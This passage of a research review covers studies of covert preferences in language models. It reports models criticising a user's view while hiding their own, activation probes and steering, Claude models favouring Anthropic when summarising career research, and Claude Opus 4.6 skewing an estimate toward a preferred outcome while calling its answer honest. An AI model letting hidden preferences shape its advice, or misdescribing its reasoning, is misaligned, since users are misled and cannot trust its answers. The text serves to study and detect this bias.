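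Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then classified each reply by whether it criticised a side without saying anything substantial in that side's favour, and whether it stated a view as the model's own. Across all subjects in the hypothetical framing, 31% of replies criticised the user's position in this one-sided way, and 85% of those didn't state a view as the model's own.

| Model | Replies that criticise the user's position | Share of those that disclose the model's view |
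|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |

"Help me think this through" invites some criticism of any view, but the models' own picks seem to have affected how often they criticised the user's position. They did so in 46% of replies when they had picked the other side and 16% when they had picked the same side.

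One of the published examples asks whether it's acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. When forced to choose, Claude Sonnet 5 said it is. It told a user who leaned towards "not acceptable" that this was probably too absolute, and told a user who leaned the other way that asking was generally fine. In both replies, the model promised to test the user's view and ended up supporting its own choice.

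The 85% figure overstates how often models hid a disagreement. Given the rates of 46% and 16%, about a quarter of the critical replies attacked a position the model itself had picked, so in those cases the model had no competing view to reveal.

Grok's figure also doesn't mean that users couldn't tell which side the model favoured. A reply that begins "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale" makes its side obvious, but the classifiers didn't count it as disclosure unless Grok presented the judgment as its own. The classifiers sometimes disagreed about whether it had, and Grok's rate among critical replies rose from 1% to 11% when one classifier's label was enough for a reply to count as disclosure.

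Pradhan and colleagues argue that models should disclose when their own position shapes their advice. This conflicts with current company standards on politics. OpenAI counts stating a political opinion as a form of bias, and Anthropic wants Claude to avoid giving unsolicited political opinions. Training a model not to state its opinions could stop it from disclosing its position without stopping that position from shaping its advice. But Anthropic's model disclosed its position most often, so a model developed under such a policy can still do so on some subjects.

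All these figures depend on other models' judgments. The two models that scored the replies agreed closely (a correlation of 0.98), but they may make the same mistakes, and the researchers had no human ratings to check them against.

### Reading a model's pick from its activations

If a model that follows the user still represents its own preference internally, researchers may be able to detect that preference before the model writes anything. Pradhan and colleagues trained probes on the activations of the three open-weight models, Ministral, Muse and Qwen, to predict whether the side named in a prompt was the one the model had picked when forced to choose.

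The result was clearest for Ministral, the model that followed users most closely on policy. Its replies showed little sign of its own side on the policy questions, but a probe identified that side with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53.

A probe could also succeed by recognising a type of statement, such as one with progressive wording if Ministral usually picked the progressive answer. This is less likely because the probes did better than chance whichever of the two answers the model had picked. Probes trained on four subject areas also worked on the fifth, whereas a probe that had learned only from politics would be of little use on code reviews.

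Probes trained on one framing also worked on the others. This is the main evidence that the models compute their position in every framing, including when they argue against it. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may track something broader, such as whether a statement sounds like something the Assistant would say. A model could use such a signal both to choose a side and to decide what to criticise, so the signal would be hard to distinguish from a position.

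Other researchers had already found political information in activations. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) probed three open models' attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and found that the models represent similar American political perspectives close together. According to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), Kim and colleagues also changed the ideology of a model's text by altering activations along the directions their probes had found. Gurgurov and colleagues used a similar method to change answers to the Political Compass Test in five languages, including Turkish and Slovenian.

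An internal map of political perspectives is the kind of knowledge a model needs to write as a liberal or a conservative, but it doesn't show where the model's own default lies. The newer probes address that question more directly, because they compare the side presented to the model with the side it would pick itself.

### Pushing against the model's pick

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether the signal affects replies, Pradhan and colleagues took a model's average activations on prompts where it agreed with the named side and subtracted its average activations on prompts where it disagreed. They then pushed the activations along this difference, against the model's own pick, while the model read the prompt and wrote its reply.

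In the hypothetical framing, Qwen's average score went from +1.29, on its own side, to −1.76, on the opposite side. Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse's barely changed on the moral questions the researchers examined most closely. A push half as strong had an intermediate effect in all three models. A random push of the same strength changed almost nothing, so disturbance alone didn't cause the reversals.

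In another control, the researchers deleted the direction from the activations. If the models relied on this direction alone, deletion should have weakened the pull, but the replies stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the models store the same information in several places. That is plausible, but it means the experiment shows only that the direction can change the advice, not that the models normally depend on it.

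The full push was also three times as large as the natural difference between agreement and disagreement, and about half of Ministral's replies were garbled and had to be excluded. The half-strength push is better evidence because it still moved Ministral in the same direction and left 96% of its replies usable.

Finally, the researchers applied the full push when they asked the models to argue against their own pick. All three still argued the requested side at close to full strength, although Qwen's own influence rose from 0.03 to 0.50. The researchers conclude that the models compute their position in every framing but use it only in some. In their account, training sets an "output policy" that determines how much of that position the models express in each kind of conversation.

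The steering result in advocacy supports this account less than it seems to. Steering pushed the models to agree with the requested side, but they were already defending it almost as strongly as the scale allows, so little could have changed whether or not they were using the signal. A more informative test would be to steer them toward disagreeing with the side they had to argue and check whether their essays weakened. The better evidence that the models don't use their position in advocacy is that m was close to zero there without steering.

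The account is therefore best supported for Ministral and Qwen, where the probe and steering results agree. It is least supported for the comparison between Muse and Claude Sonnet 5, because Muse had the weakest probe results of the three open models and hardly responded to steering, and the researchers had no access to Sonnet's activations. That comparison still depends mostly on what the two models wrote when a prompt made them choose.

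Pradhan and colleagues also tried steering a model towards the user's view only when a probe indicated that the model disagreed. This could remove a hidden bias from the model's advice, but it would do so by making the model support whatever the user already believed.

### Preferences in answers about other things

A model's preferences can also affect answers to questions that don't ask for an opinion. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in its title for cases where a model's values influence an answer against the user's wishes. It calls the leakage covert if a user who took the model's statements at face value would believe the answer was unbiased.

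One of their tests concerns career advice. A user with an interesting job has been offered better-paid but duller work at another company, and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. The researchers varied which companies the prompt named. All the Claude models they tested described the research as more favourable to leaving when Anthropic had made the offer than when Anthropic was the current employer. OpenAI's models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

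Both the choice of papers and the summaries contributed. Claude Fable 5 cited a well-known paper on how employees can make dull jobs more meaningful in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also gave more support to leaving. Fable mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 54.6% of its replies about an Anthropic offer, while most other models did so in less than 1% of theirs.

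In a more artificial test, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. The researchers measured

bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at about 0.8, which means that about 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, which means that 58% of its estimates did.

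The models also differed in how openly they did this. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million and lowering the figure in steps to 36 million, while repeatedly calling its answer honest. Qwen3.6 often stated in its reasoning that it was aiming for the good side.

These tests don't rank the models fairly. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tasks on Claude models, so the tasks are more likely to expose biases in Claude than in other models. A model that shows no bias may also simply have no preference between the outcomes. For the company questions, the researchers inferred Claude's preference for Anthropic from the same kind of behaviour they use that preference to explain.

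They avoided that problem in a test on leisure activities by first asking the models how much they liked each one. When GPT-5.5 then had to pick randomly between two activities, its earlier ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it chose each activity. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model could use a coin-flip tool. The researchers acknowledge that even these ratings may partly reflect what the model judges to be good for the user.

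Pradhan and colleagues studied a related effect, but a user's opinion on student debt is a legitimate part of a conversation about that subject. An employer's name, however, shouldn't change how a model describes the research on job satisfaction. An opinion survey wouldn't reveal that a model's preferences affect which papers it cites.

### What changes during role-play

When a model argues for a view it didn't pick, it might also start to represent the view's claims as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas, including Darwin. They collected false statements that each person would probably have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They then used probes trained to distinguish true statements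 from false ones to measure whether Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B represented these statements as true or false.

A system prompt made Llama identify as the person every time, but it changed the model's representation of truth only a little. For all 15 personas, the probe scored falsehoods the person would have believed as less false than those the person would have rejected. The model thus seems to track which falsehoods Darwin, for example, would have accepted, while still representing most of them as false.

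Training changed more than prompting did, depending on the method. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one, training Llama on 300 answers in character moved the character's false beliefs up by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14.2% of the time when challenged. A more thorough method, which trains a model on a written description of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself, moved them up by 0.12 and raised the defence rate to 62.3%.

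The largest shift, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. The comparison is only approximate because that figure comes from different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities. But a persona prompt and a change in training can evidently lead a model to make similar statements while affecting its internals differently.

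Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found larger changes when the personas were political. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then compared the positions of 9,493 common words in its activations. With no persona, a word's closeness to "liberal" was unrelated to its closeness to "good" (a correlation of 0.02). The correlation rose to 0.75 with the liberal persona, while under the conservative persona, closeness to "conservative" had a correlation of 0.79 with closeness to "good". Seven other models changed in similar ways.

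They also trained truth and morality probes on uncontroversial statements while the model had no persona, then applied the probes to contested statements. The probe readings shifted towards the side of whichever persona the model was using. For example, they expected the claim that there was massive voter fraud in the 2020 US election to score higher on the truth probe when the model answered as a conservative.

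The two studies used different kinds of statements, which may explain much of the disagreement. The aether is a settled error, and a model can still firmly represent its existence as false while playing Darwin. A contested political claim may start closer to the boundary between true and false, so a smaller shift could move it across. It's also unclear whether the political persona changed what the model itself represents as true or the probes detected what the persona would call true.

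This uncertainty matters to anyone trying to read a model's default position from its activations. Pradhan and colleagues showed that their probes worked across three framings, including one that asked for a first-person argument, but they didn't test them with political personas. Work by Kozlowski and colleagues suggests that the same probe could give a different reading with those personas.
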